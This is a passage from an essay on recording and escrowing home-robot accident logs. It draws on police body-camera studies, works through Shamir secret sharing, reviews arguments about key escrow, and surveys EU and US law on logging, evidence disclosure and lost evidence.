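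*Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Police use of force was 11% lower and complaints were 18% lower after the reforms, but neither result was statistically significant. These averages cover training and other measures as well as cameras.

Body cameras might reduce complaints even if officers behave as before. New Jersey police can show footage to someone who is about to complain, and some people may then decide not to. *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (2020) concluded that it was unclear how or why cameras reduce complaints.

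This evidence is a poor basis for promising that a log will make a home robot safer. Recording will not stop a worn finger cable from snapping. An operator might take more care if she knows the robot logs her commands, but the Washington trial gives little reason to expect a large effect.

### Does it help establish what happened?

The second claim has better support, though more from individual cases than from experiments. Madison's police tried cameras in one district from April to July 2024. According to a report quoted in Forward Lookout's *Deeper Dive into Body Camera Report*, the cameras might improve evidence collection, but there was no significant change in police behaviour. The department has since promised to buy cameras, after police fatally shot Corey Ruiz.

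The Washington trial found no detectable effect on whether prosecutors pursued charges or how the cases ended. But the researchers could follow charges made at arrest only until prosecutors changed them, so the trial was a weak test of the footage as evidence.

In July 2026, ICE officers killed a homebuilder in Houston and a motorist in Maine within days of each other, and no body camera recorded either shooting. *Lack of body cameras on ICE agents fuels more uncertainty* (Alvarez, Lybrand and Levenson, 2026) reported that the missing recordings added to the uncertainty over what had happened. Federal agents' cameras did record the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January of that year, but seven months later the border agency had still not released the footage, so outsiders could not use it to check the official account.

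Even after someone obtains footage, it has limits as evidence. According to Portland's directive, a camera may not capture the whole incident or what the officer actually saw. Video of a robot is more limited still, because footage of the hand opening can't show whether the command came from an operator or the model. The robot's log can show this if it was running and someone other than the suspect can read it.

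### Public duty and private life

Police officers accept cameras as part of a job that lets them arrest people and use force. The public pays them and has a strong claim to know how they use that power. A family at home has no such power, and strangers have no comparable claim to watch them. Police departments can also discipline an officer who leaves a camera off, but no employer oversees residents in their own home.

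A home robot could also record far more than a police officer does. An officer in the Washington trial produced about 665 videos a year, averaging just over 11 minutes each, for a total of roughly 120 hours. A robot active for four hours a day would film for 1,460 hours a year if its cameras ran throughout, about twelve times as much, and nearly all of it would be indoors.

New Jersey tells police officers not to film when children at a school or patients in a treatment area would be in view, unless the officers are dealing with a crime or an emergency or expect to use force. It also requires departments to mark any recording that shows a child or the inside of a home. Viewing a marked recording requires permission from a prosecutor or a senior officer the prosecutor has authorised. By that standard, all of a home robot's indoor video would need special protection.

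A person under arrest can't walk away from a body camera, but the encounter ends and the officer leaves, whereas a child lives with a home robot for years. A frail man who needs the robot to get out of bed can't realistically refuse its cameras, and a live-in carer may have to accept them to keep her job. Guests can leave if they know the robot is recording.

Giving the recordings to a public authority could also expose them to public records requests. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2025) ordered police to release body camera footage under the state's public records law, finding that the law has no explicit exemption for information the police receive about a person they never arrest or charge. That openness makes sense for records of police work, but if a government agency stored household robot logs, a neighbour or journalist might be able to request them unless lawmakers clearly exempted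 them.

The remote operator is the person in a robot accident who most resembles a police officer. She is at work, her employer can train and discipline her, and she is controlling a machine in somebody else's home. The strict police rules suit her sessions. Under those rules, recording starts automatically, she cannot stop it, and she must explain any interruption. Residents should have more freedom. If a teenager tells the robot to stop filming her, the log should note the request and its time, but the teenager shouldn't have to give a reason.

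## Can escrow open a record to investigators and to no one else?

The scalded visitor needs a copy of the record that the resident and the maker cannot destroy, while the household needs the record to stay closed until someone has a good reason to open it. Escrow is meant to meet both needs by having outsiders hold the record, or the keys to it, and release it only under conditions set in advance.

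### Where to keep the recording and the key

In one arrangement, the robot encrypts a clip and uploads it to an outside party that does not have the key, such as a storage company. The clip then survives if the resident smashes the robot or the house burns down. But a 90-second clip from the robot imagined earlier is about 0.5 GB, which would take about 200 seconds to upload over a home connection at 20 megabits a second. A resident could stop the upload by unplugging the router within three minutes. The motor history for the same 90 seconds is only 4.3 MB and would upload in under two seconds, so the robot should send that and the event log first.

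In another arrangement, the recording stays in the robot and only the key goes to an outsider. BitLocker, which encrypts the disks of Windows computers, works this way when the owner backs up the recovery key to Microsoft's cloud. In early 2025 the FBI served a warrant on Microsoft in a fraud investigation in Guam, and the company handed over the keys to three laptops, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*. McCann (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Hands US Gov't Encryption Keys Amid Festering European Data Sovereignty Tensions* that this was reportedly the first known case of Microsoft giving such keys to law enforcement. Microsoft receives about 20 requests for keys a year and often can't help, because the user never backed one up to its cloud.

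The FBI needed both the laptops and the keys. Keeping the keys apart from the data protects privacy, since a thief who stole every key from Microsoft would still have to steal the computers. But it preserves evidence poorly, because the key is useless if the resident destroys the robot's memory card.

A third option is to split the key among several holders so that none of them can open the recording alone. This works wherever the recording is stored, but it doesn't make the recording harder to destroy.

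### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir used geometry instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, so if the secret is the height where a line crosses the vertical axis, any two people who each know a different point elsewhere on the line can find it by combining their points.

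The method uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Suppose the prime is 17 and the secret is 7. The robot picks a random slope, 5, which gives the line

y = 7 + 5x (mod 17)

It gives each of three holders the value at a different x:

- At x = 1, the share is 12.
- At x = 2, the sum is 17, so the share is 0.
- At x = 3, the sum is 22, so the share is 5.

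The first and third holders can recover the secret as follows:

1. From x = 1 to x = 3, the value goes from 12 to 5, a change of −7, which is the same as 10 modulo 17.
2. That change took two steps, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5.
3. One step back from x = 1, the value is 12 − 5 = 7.

The first holder alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 12 modulo 17. The secret could be, for example, 7 with a slope of 5, 3 with a slope of 9, or 16 with a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Since the robot chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and the holder learns nothing about the secret from the share. A real key would have 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and the prime would be larger than that. To require three holders instead of two, the robot would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

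For each clip, the robot would encrypt the clip with a new key, split the key into shares and erase the original key. It would then encrypt each share with one holder's public key and store the encrypted shares next to the clip. Nobody would contact the holders until someone wanted the clip opened, so they would not learn when accidents happen. *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications* (2020) uses a similar method for office documents but leaves the encrypted shares with an escrow service. The method works only if nobody tricks the holders into decrypting their shares and whoever splits the key gives out genuine ones. In a robot, the maker's software splits the key, so the holders should occasionally open a test clip of an empty room to check that their shares work.

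### Who should hold the shares?

Suppose the resident, an independent body such as an accident investigation office, and a court officer share control of a clip, and any two of them can open it. If the resident refuses, the other two can still open the clip, so a court may never need to decide whether it can force him to enter a password, which is a difficult question in American law. Cohen, Scheffler and Varia (2022) argue in *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* that the government should have to show that it is not relying on the person's truthfulness.

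If the independent body closes down or loses its key, the resident and the court officer can still open the clip. The clip stays closed if any two holders refuse to open it.

The independent body and the court officer could also collude to open a clip without the resident's knowledge. They would first need the encrypted file. If it exists only in the robot, somebody has to go to the house to get it. If a storage company has a copy, they could get it with the company's help or by stealing it. The resident and the independent body could likewise open a clip without a court. That seems fine when the resident wants to know how he burned his own hand, but less so when the clip shows somebody else.

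Shamir's method can give holders unequal weight. The robot could split the key into four shares, require three of them, and give the court officer two. Opening a clip would then take the court officer and one other holder. But if the court officer lost those two shares, every clip would become unreadable, and a slow court could hold up a small insurance claim for months. The simpler rule is probably better for most accidents, as long as the independent body requires a court order when a clip shows people who have not agreed to the opening.

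### The case against escrow

Most of the thinking about escrow comes from a dispute over police access to encrypted messages. In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys a third party would keep for the authorities. The government stopped pushing for escrow in 2000, after industry and some allies resisted. When British and American officials revived the idea, fifteen computer scientists and security experts responded with *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

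They argued that whoever holds the keys becomes a target, because a thief who steals them can read everything they protect. Many modern systems discard each key right after using it so that a later break-in exposes little, but an escrow key has to be kept, and its theft exposes every record ever sealed with it. Escrow also adds complexity, which makes flaws more likely, and the mechanism is hard to test because police would normally use it in secret.

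Evidence from telephone networks shows that wiretapping functions can be misused. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people used those in a Vodafone Greece switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. The wiretapping lasted ten months and was discovered only because some text messages were not delivered. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people over a decade.

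A more recent breach strengthens the argument. A hacking group known as Salt Typhoon broke into the "lawful intercept" systems of several American telephone companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attributed the campaign to China and confirmed that the intruders had copied information subject to court-ordered requests. The privacy group EPIC (2025) stressed that a law had required the companies to build these systems.

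Governments can also pressure anyone who can hold keys. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud backups accessible, and the order covered users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. Apple had offered an option that kept the keys on users' own devices, where it could not reach them. In February 2025 it withdrew that option in Britain, as The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* recounts. A later order concerned British users. In August 2026 the civil liberties group Liberty (2026) reported that a tribunal had notified it of a second complaint by Apple.

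The European Union wants lawful access too. The European Commission announced a "Technology Roadmap" to identify ways for police to read encrypted data while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights. The digital rights group EFF and more than 80 other organisations, companies and experts urged the Commission to change its approach. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, quoted a colleague who described the plan as a roadmap for "a square that is also round", implying that its goals contradict each other.

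### Making each opening visible or costly

Matthew Green and Daniel Weitzner, who both co-wrote *Keys under doormats*, later worked on ways to expose or limit abuse. Weitzner's group started from American court orders for people's online data, which judges often seal. Judge Stephen Smith had complained that courts forget to lift these seals, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. The group's 2018 paper, *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues), describes a system in which judges, police and companies each publish cryptographic commitments to what they ordered, requested or handed over. Zero-knowledge proofs then show that these match. The judges can also jointly compute totals, such as how many of them ordered data from Google more than ten times, without revealing any single case.

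Holders of robot keys could likewise publish a record each time they unseal a share. Suppose 10,000 robots normally lead to 40 openings a month. If the published total rose to 4,000, journalists and regulators would ask why, even though they couldn't see whose clips had been opened. But as Frankle and colleagues acknowledge, no technology can make people log honestly. Two dishonest holders could open a clip without publishing a record.

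In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021) tried to close that gap by making decryption impossible until the police publish information about the warrant. The warrant must also fit a public policy, which could cap the number of people under surveillance. For messages sent after the warrant takes effect, they found a construction that works in theory. Older messages are much harder, because the sender has to encrypt them before anyone knows whether an investigation will follow. Opening them only after publication would require extractable witness encryption, which lets someone decrypt a file only by proving a stated fact and probably cannot exist in its general form.

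A robot encrypts its clip before anyone has asked for it, which is the harder of the two cases. The nearest practical substitute is probably protected hardware in each holder's office that unseals a share only after checking that the request appears in a public log. The hardware would be safer in an office than in a suspect's home.

Other designs make it expensive to open a record. Green and colleagues describe one by Wright and Varia in which the police must solve a puzzle that takes a great deal of computing power. *Seldom* (2024) objects that this limits how often people open records, but not who opens them, and leaves no visible sign that a record was opened. After a home accident, a high price would also unfairly favour the robot's maker, because a visitor with a burn could not afford, say, $50,000 to open a clip.

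Making access slow is fairer than making it expensive. *Seldom* mentions a proposal for storage that opens only after someone has had physical possession of it for hours or days. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes a proposal in which every device encrypts its own master key with the manufacturer's public key, with safeguards against mass unlocking and a delay before access. Both proposals would stop the police from reading thousands of robots at once, but they would do little against a resident, who has possession of the robot all day.

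### What changes when the record is a short clip

An escrow system for robots would put far less at risk than one for all private messages. If each of 10,000 robots saves one 90-second clip a week, and the escrow holders can open each clip for 30 days, they could open about 43,000 clips at any moment, or about 1,070 hours of recording. A central feed from the same robots, each active for four hours a day, would collect 1.2 million hours over 30 days.

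Several of the objections in *Keys under doormats* are much weaker for home robot logs. Abelson and colleagues argued that police want access so quickly that splitting keys or keeping them offline would be impractical. An accident investigator can usually wait a week, so the key holders can do both. Disputes between countries also matter less, since a home robot rarely crosses a border and all the key holders can be in the country where it is used. Abelson and colleagues accept that many companies already keep keys to their employees' laptops, and that this works tolerably well in a well-regulated industry under a single legal system.

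They add that an escrow holder may turn out to be "a counterparty in litigation", which rules out the robot's maker as the holder. They also warn that, with a common type of encryption, someone who receives the key can forge a message as well as read it. The roots the notary already holds would expose a clip forged this way.

Theft remains a problem because, as Green and colleagues point out, a stolen decryption key can be used repeatedly without leaving a trace. If the key is split between two holders, a thief has to steal both parts and also obtain the clips, but the theft might still go unnoticed.

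Critics have good reason to worry about government pressure, even if each clip is short. A government could order the maker to loosen the robot's triggers until almost every minute counted as an incident, which would turn the escrow system into a central feed. Publishing the robot's software would expose such a change, unless the order was secret, as British ones are. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes splitting knowledge of who is behind an AI agent between two Chinese agencies. It argues that the split answers the objection about concentrated targets, but admits that it has no answer to the objection about precedent.

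Refusing to build any escrow also has drawbacks. Kleppmann (2021) argues in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* that police who lack a lawful way in resort to exploiting secret software flaws without oversight. He would prefer an open mechanism with safeguards. If a robot had no escrow, investigators would similarly turn to people like the specialist who recovered Tesla's data in the Florida case. Escrow therefore seems defensible for short incident clips if the rules for saving them are public and hard to change, but it would be much harder to defend for continuous video.

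### When the people in the house are in conflict

Suppose a man owns the robot, set up its account and controls his partner. If each adult in the house had a separate share, he could force her to give him hers, and with two of the three shares he could open every clip of her. The household should therefore have only one share, with a copy for each adult. Coercing her would then not get him a second share, and she could still take her own copy to the independent body.

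Escrow can limit a record to investigators only if the owner's app can't open the clips directly. An owner who wants to find out how his vase broke would have to apply to the independent body like anybody else, which many owners would resent. Escrow also doesn't stop him from spying on someone in the home in other ways, such as through a live view, if the robot has one.

A jealous partner might also try to deceive the independent body by forging a court order or falsely claiming an injury. Frankle and colleagues recall a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. The body should therefore confirm every order directly with the court. If the other partner requests the record, notifying the owner could put her in danger. The body could delay the notice, but it should publish an end date for the delay, or the secrecy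 may outlast the danger, as it does with Judge Smith's seals.

A carer accused by a family needs the same right to request an opening as the family has. The daughter who found the bruise has access to the household's share of the key, but a carer who comes in by the day does not. If a clip shows the carer catching the old man as he slipped, the family may not want to open it. The family might also ask for every clip from the past two weeks in the hope of finding some other fault. Because each clip has its own key, the holders can open only the one from Monday afternoon. They should show it to both sides at the same time.

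Guests and children never agreed to be recorded. Requiring consent from everyone in a clip would let the person who caused the harm block access, but ignoring guests and children could let lawyers and insurance staff see a child in the bath. One answer is to treat the clip like police footage. An investigator at the independent body would see the original, including the child, and everyone else would get a redacted version. A label on the robot with the body's contact details would let a guest make a request without an account. Parents would normally act for a child, but a parent may be the suspect, so a teacher or a doctor must also be able to make a request.

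Some victims cannot ask, because they are unconscious, have dementia or have died. The rules for preserving a clip should therefore be much looser than the rules for opening one. A hospital or a neighbour could ask the holders to preserve a clip, and nobody would see it until two holders agreed to open it. A man who lives alone and dies after a fall may not be found for weeks, so the robot could also request preservation itself after two days without any sign of a person. Holidays would set off false alarms, which would tell the holders that the house might be empty. The only other effect would be that some unreadable files were kept a little longer.

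### Deleting a recording by destroying its key

A household cannot check whether a storage company has deleted a clip and all its backups. But if the holders destroy the key, every copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten ones. The robot can use the same method for data it stores at home, because a memory card may keep old data in spare areas after the robot has overwritten it.

Destroying a key leaves the clip's hash in the log. This fits *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a draft standard for people and AI agents who work together, which advises keeping hashes in the permanent record and sensitive content in encrypted storage.

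With a split key, deletion could run on a monthly schedule:

1. On 1 August, each holder creates a new pair of keys, and the robot uses the public ones to seal the shares of every clip it saves that month.
2. On 30 September, each holder destroys the private key for August. A clip from 1 August has then lasted 60 days, and one from 31 August has lasted 30.
3. If someone has asked to preserve a clip, the holders first unseal their shares of that clip and seal them again with a key that will last longer.

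Someone who stole the holders' current keys in October could not open anything from August except the preserved clips. The deletion works if two of the three holders are honest, because the third holder's single share reveals nothing. But preserving a clip also takes two holders, so a request sent to one holder has to reach a second before the deadline.

A clip may have to be kept for years during a lawsuit, which gives thieves time to collect shares one by one. Shamir's remedy is to replace the line with a new one that has the same secret. In the earlier example, the holders could change 7 + 5x to 7 + 11x, which turns the shares 12, 0 and 5 into 1, 12 and 6. They can do this without recovering the secret by each adding the value of 6x to their old share, modulo 17. The three values are 6, 12 and 1. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 12, and later the third holder's new one,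 6, would calculate a secret of 15 instead of 7.

Nobody can prove that they have destroyed every copy of a key. Two dishonest holders could agree to keep their keys and open a clip ten years later, if the encrypted file still existed. The shares also depend on public-key encryption, and a large quantum computer could break the most widely used kinds. A robot sold today may film a toddler who will still be alive in 2100, so it should encrypt its shares with newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

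## What does the law require to be recorded and handed over?

Escrow holders can release a clip only if the robot recorded one. Several new European Union laws affect what a machine must record, but it is unclear which of them cover a humanoid that does housework. American law sets few rules on what a home robot records. It deals mainly with how people obtain evidence and what happens if someone loses it.

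### Logging under the Machinery Regulation

The most specific duties come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but the EU later corrected the date, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software. The regulation has three logging requirements:

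- A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, legitimate or not, and in hardware that gives access to safety-critical software.
- It must keep a log of interventions, and of each version of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after the upload.
- A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also record data on how its software-based safety systems make decisions, and keep that data for a year.

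In the kettle case, these records could show that the maker had installed an update the night before, if the update counted as safety software. They could also show that a safety limiter had weakened the grip. But the rules on interventions seem to apply to changes to the machine, so they probably don't cover an operator who steers it. A robot could meet all three requirements without recording who or what ordered its hand to open.

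Five years is longer than the one year suggested earlier for event entries, but a list of software versions takes up almost no space. A robot updated weekly would accumulate 260 entries over five years, or 52 kB at 200 bytes each.

The regulation requires the five-year log and the one-year data "exclusively" to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. One of those requirements is that objects the machine is holding must not fall, so an authority could use the logs to investigate the kettle accident. But the regulation gives the visitor with the scalded arm no right to read them. Lawyers may argue about whether "exclusively" prevents a court from ordering the logs' release.

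These requirements apply only if a home robot counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives, but it does not define "household appliance". The European Commission's guide to the older machinery directive describes these appliances as equipment for housekeeping tasks such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A robot vacuum fits that description. A humanoid that washes dishes might fit it too, but one that lifts a frail person out of a chair probably doesn't. A maker might therefore avoid the logging duties by advertising its robot only for chores.

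The regulation does not define "self-evolving" either. A model that keeps learning in the home seems to qualify, but one that the maker trains in advance and then freezes may not. The Commission's new guide could settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved a chapter on protection against corruption in November 2026, but the drafters had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

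### When a home robot is high-risk

The EU's AI Act has broader logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the maker, to keep for at least six months any logs under its control. A log that stays in the home is not under the maker's control, so Article 19 does not require the maker to collect it. The act places a similar duty on organisations that use high-risk systems, but not on residents who use a robot privately.

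Providers must also report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health and serious harm to property (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The deadline is 10 days after a death, 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days otherwise. Near misses do not count, and a minor scald might not either. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. That would rule out a quick remote update to replace the software the robot was running when it dropped the kettle.

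These duties will apply to machinery indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July, moved machinery into the part of the AI Act that covers products to which most of the act does not apply directly. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on logs and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

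A product is high-risk under the AI Act's product rules if the law requires an outside body to assess it and its AI is either a safety component or itself a regulated product. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that carries boiling water across a kitchen seems to be a safety component.

Whether a home robot needs an outside assessment is less certain. The Machinery Regulation requires one for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping when a person is in the way. If a maker used conventional software for every safety function, its robot might not need an outside assessment, and so might not fall under the high-risk rules, even if a learned model controlled its hands.

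A robot that counts as a household appliance would probably not be high-risk either. The radio equipment rules would apply to it and may require an outside assessment of its wireless features. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that an assessment required only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as harmless electromagnetic interference, does not make a product high-risk.

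A robot could also count as high-risk if it recognises emotions. The AI Act lists emotion recognition from biometric data, such as faces or voices, as a high-risk use, and the rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. A companion robot that judged its owner's mood would then need automatic logs even if it had no arms. But a maker that had lawfully sold even one unit of that model in the EU before the deadline could keep selling the model without complying until it significantly changed the design.

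### Making the manufacturer disclose evidence

For the visitor, the most useful EU law is probably the new Product Liability Directive, which lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving that anyone was negligent. It covers products, including software, that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that has no comparable disclosure rule, so two robots of the same model could fall under different rules. Under the new directive, a claim would proceed as follows:

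1. The visitor presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and a witness statement.
2. At her request, the court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
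4. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

The visitor must still prove that she was hurt and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both, provided she shows that they are likely. Makers also remain liable under the directive for defects introduced by software updates they control.

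These rules work best when the maker holds the evidence. If the log never left the house, the maker may have nothing to disclose, and nobody can accuse it of withholding anything. A maker might prefer to collect no data for that reason.

Another presumption reduces this incentive. The court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A recital, part of the directive's introductory text, extends this presumption to products that lack a means of logging required by law. The visitor could benefit from the absence of a log, but only if the law required the robot to have one. If the robot counts as a household appliance, she may lose that advantage.

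The maker can request evidence too, so a resident who sued the maker over his own burn might have to hand over the relevant part of the log. If the visitor sued the maker, the resident would be a third party, and she would have to rely on her country's rules of procedure to get the log from him. If she sued him over a careless command, the directive would not apply, because it covers only businesses such as makers and importers.

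### What people can demand from the robot or its maker

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given the owner or renter of a connected product a right to the data it generates. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users easy, free access to the data, directly from the product where that is relevant and technically feasible. Sellers must tell buyers before the sale whether the product can store data on the device or on a remote server, and for how long.

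An owner could use this right to have an independent engineer examine the robot's motor readings. The act covers raw and lightly processed data, but not information inferred from that data through substantial further analysis. A maker might argue that this exclusion applies to the model's estimate of the table's position. The visitor is not a user of the robot, so the act gives her no right to the data.

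The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request personal data that an organisation holds about them, so she may have a right to ask the maker for any video of herself from the operator's session. She probably could not make the same demand of the resident, because the GDPR exempts what individuals do as part of a "purely personal or household activity".

This exemption makes a local log easier to keep, since a family does not take on a company's data protection duties merely by storing one. But in 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed a public street. *Policing the smart home* (Urquhart, Miranda and Podoletz, 2022) cites a 2021 English case suggesting that homeowners can face data protection duties if their cameras intrude on a neighbour's home. Families who use a robot to monitor a paid carer may also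 fall outside the exemption.

The exemption does not cover data the maker collects for itself. The maker would need a legal basis for a central feed, and it could collect and keep only what was necessary for a stated purpose. The chance of a future injury would be a weak justification for storing all the video from times when nothing went wrong.

| EU law | Main effect on a robot's records | Applies |
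|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Users can obtain the robot's data | Since 12 September 2025; design rule for products marketed after 12 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect | Products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Logs of interventions, safety software and some safety decisions | 20 January 2027 |
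| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Automatic event logs and incident reports | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for machinery | Similar duties, added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

### When evidence disappears in an American lawsuit

US federal law appears to have no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation's logging rules. Makers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. But that duty does not require the robot to keep a log.

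Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in federal courts. It applies only if a party should have preserved the evidence for a current or foreseeable lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost something that other evidence cannot replace. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge can instruct the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the whole case, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

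That standard is hard to meet, and the judge in the Benavides case found too little evidence of intent to impose such a penalty on Tesla. The EU's presumption is easier to trigger because the court will presume a defect when a maker withholds evidence, even without proof of a motive. However, it applies only to evidence at the maker's disposal, unlike the American rule, which covers lost evidence.

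If the robot's video buffer overwrites the clip ten minutes after the kettle falls, before anyone has reason to expect a lawsuit, the resident has probably not breached any duty to preserve it. But if the visitor writes to him the next morning asking him to preserve the log, and he then wipes it, he risks sanctions, and the letter is evidence that he knew the log might be needed in a lawsuit. She should send a similar letter to the maker, which may hold a record of the operator's session.

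Once she sues, she can demand relevant records from the other parties and subpoena them from people outside the case. A resident who receives a subpoena can object that it asks for too much, or ask the judge to limit who may see a clip of his children, but he can't refuse just because the log is private. Many lawsuits over home accidents will go to state courts, which have their own rules on lost evidence.

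### What a resident can refuse the police

American police generally need a warrant to enter a home and seize a robot. If they don't have one, the resident can refuse, except in an emergency. Another adult who lives there may be able to consent to a search of shared areas, but usually not over the objection of a resident who is present. If the police have a valid warrant, the resident cannot lawfully stop them from taking the robot. It is less clear whether they can make the resident unlock it.

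If the data sits on a company's servers, the resident may never get the chance to refuse to hand it over. *Robots in the Home* (Kaminski, 2019; first published in 2015) describes an inconsistency in American privacy law. A company that receives household data may have a duty to protect it. Yet under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, people who share information with a company take the risk that police will obtain it without a warrant. The Supreme Court narrowed that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires police to get a warrant for seven days or more of a phone's location records. Courts may extend this protection to a robot's map of someone's movements indoors, but a resident cannot count on it.

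The best-known request for household recordings came after Victor Collins died in James Bates's hot tub in Arkansas in 2015. Prosecutors charged Bates with murder and sought recordings from his Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Amazon resisted but handed over the data in 2017, after Bates agreed. A smart water meter had also recorded unusually heavy use, which police took as a sign that someone had washed away evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charge later in 2017 because the evidence supported more than one reasonable explanation, so Urquhart and colleagues' claim that the devices "helped solve" the murder overstates their value.

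Amazon could contest the request because it held the recordings. If the log were stored locally, the police would have to go to the resident, who would have fewer legal resources than Amazon. But he would usually know that someone wanted his data, and the police could not search thousands of homes with one request to a company.

Courts can also limit how much they demand. In a New Hampshire double murder case, a court sought two days of Echo recordings. For an accident at a known time, a few minutes of a robot's log might be enough.

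Household data has been most useful when it contradicted a specific story. In the 2015 Connecticut killing of Connie Dabate, her fitness tracker showed her moving an hour after the only witness said she had been killed. Investigators used this alongside other evidence. Urquhart and colleagues warn that the person using a shared device may not be the account holder. A robot's log might likewise show that a command came from the resident's phone, but not that somebody else was holding it.

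### When making the recording is a crime

Someone can win a lawsuit with a recording and later be convicted for making it. *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes a husband in Taiwan who suspected his wife of having an affair. In December 2023 he tried to talk to her through the app of their robot vacuum, and its camera showed her being intimate with another man. He saved the video, sued them both and won about $16,000. The Taoyuan District Court later sentenced him to five months in jail and fined him about $4,700 for filming a private act without their consent.

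Fradella and colleagues consider both rulings defensible. Together, though, they do little to deter a jealous partner who cares more about winning the first case than about the punishment in the second. Owning the robot did not entitle the husband to record whatever its camera could see, and the same could apply to someone who saves clips of a guest. In some American states, including California, recording a confidential conversation requires the consent of everyone in it, so a robot that keeps all speech, rather than only the commands addressed to it, could get its owner into legal trouble.

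### Central feeds and tamper evidence

None of these laws requires a central feed. The AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale by collecting and analysing performance data throughout each system's life. The Omnibus will extend a version of this duty to machinery, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A maker might cite the duty to justify a continuous data stream, but fault codes, part numbers and injury reports could probably satisfy it.

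Reports from people matter even where companies monitor their systems automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure comes from data centres, so it is weak evidence of how often residents would report a robot's mistakes, such as dropping a kettle. But it suggests that a central feed would miss many problems.

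The law requires some tamper evidence, though mainly for software. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their programs and to protect data critical to meeting the safety requirements. It does not clearly extend this protection to an accident log, and a maker could comply without a hash chain or an outside notary. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, is meant to supply the technical detail, according to IBF Solutions.

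The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Connected products will have to protect stored data against changes "not authorised by the user" and report any corruption. That helps against an intruder but not against a resident who edits his own log, because he is the user. The act also requires products to record access and changes to data, but it lets the user opt out. The opt-out makes sense for privacy, but it would let the resident switch off a record that might incriminate him.

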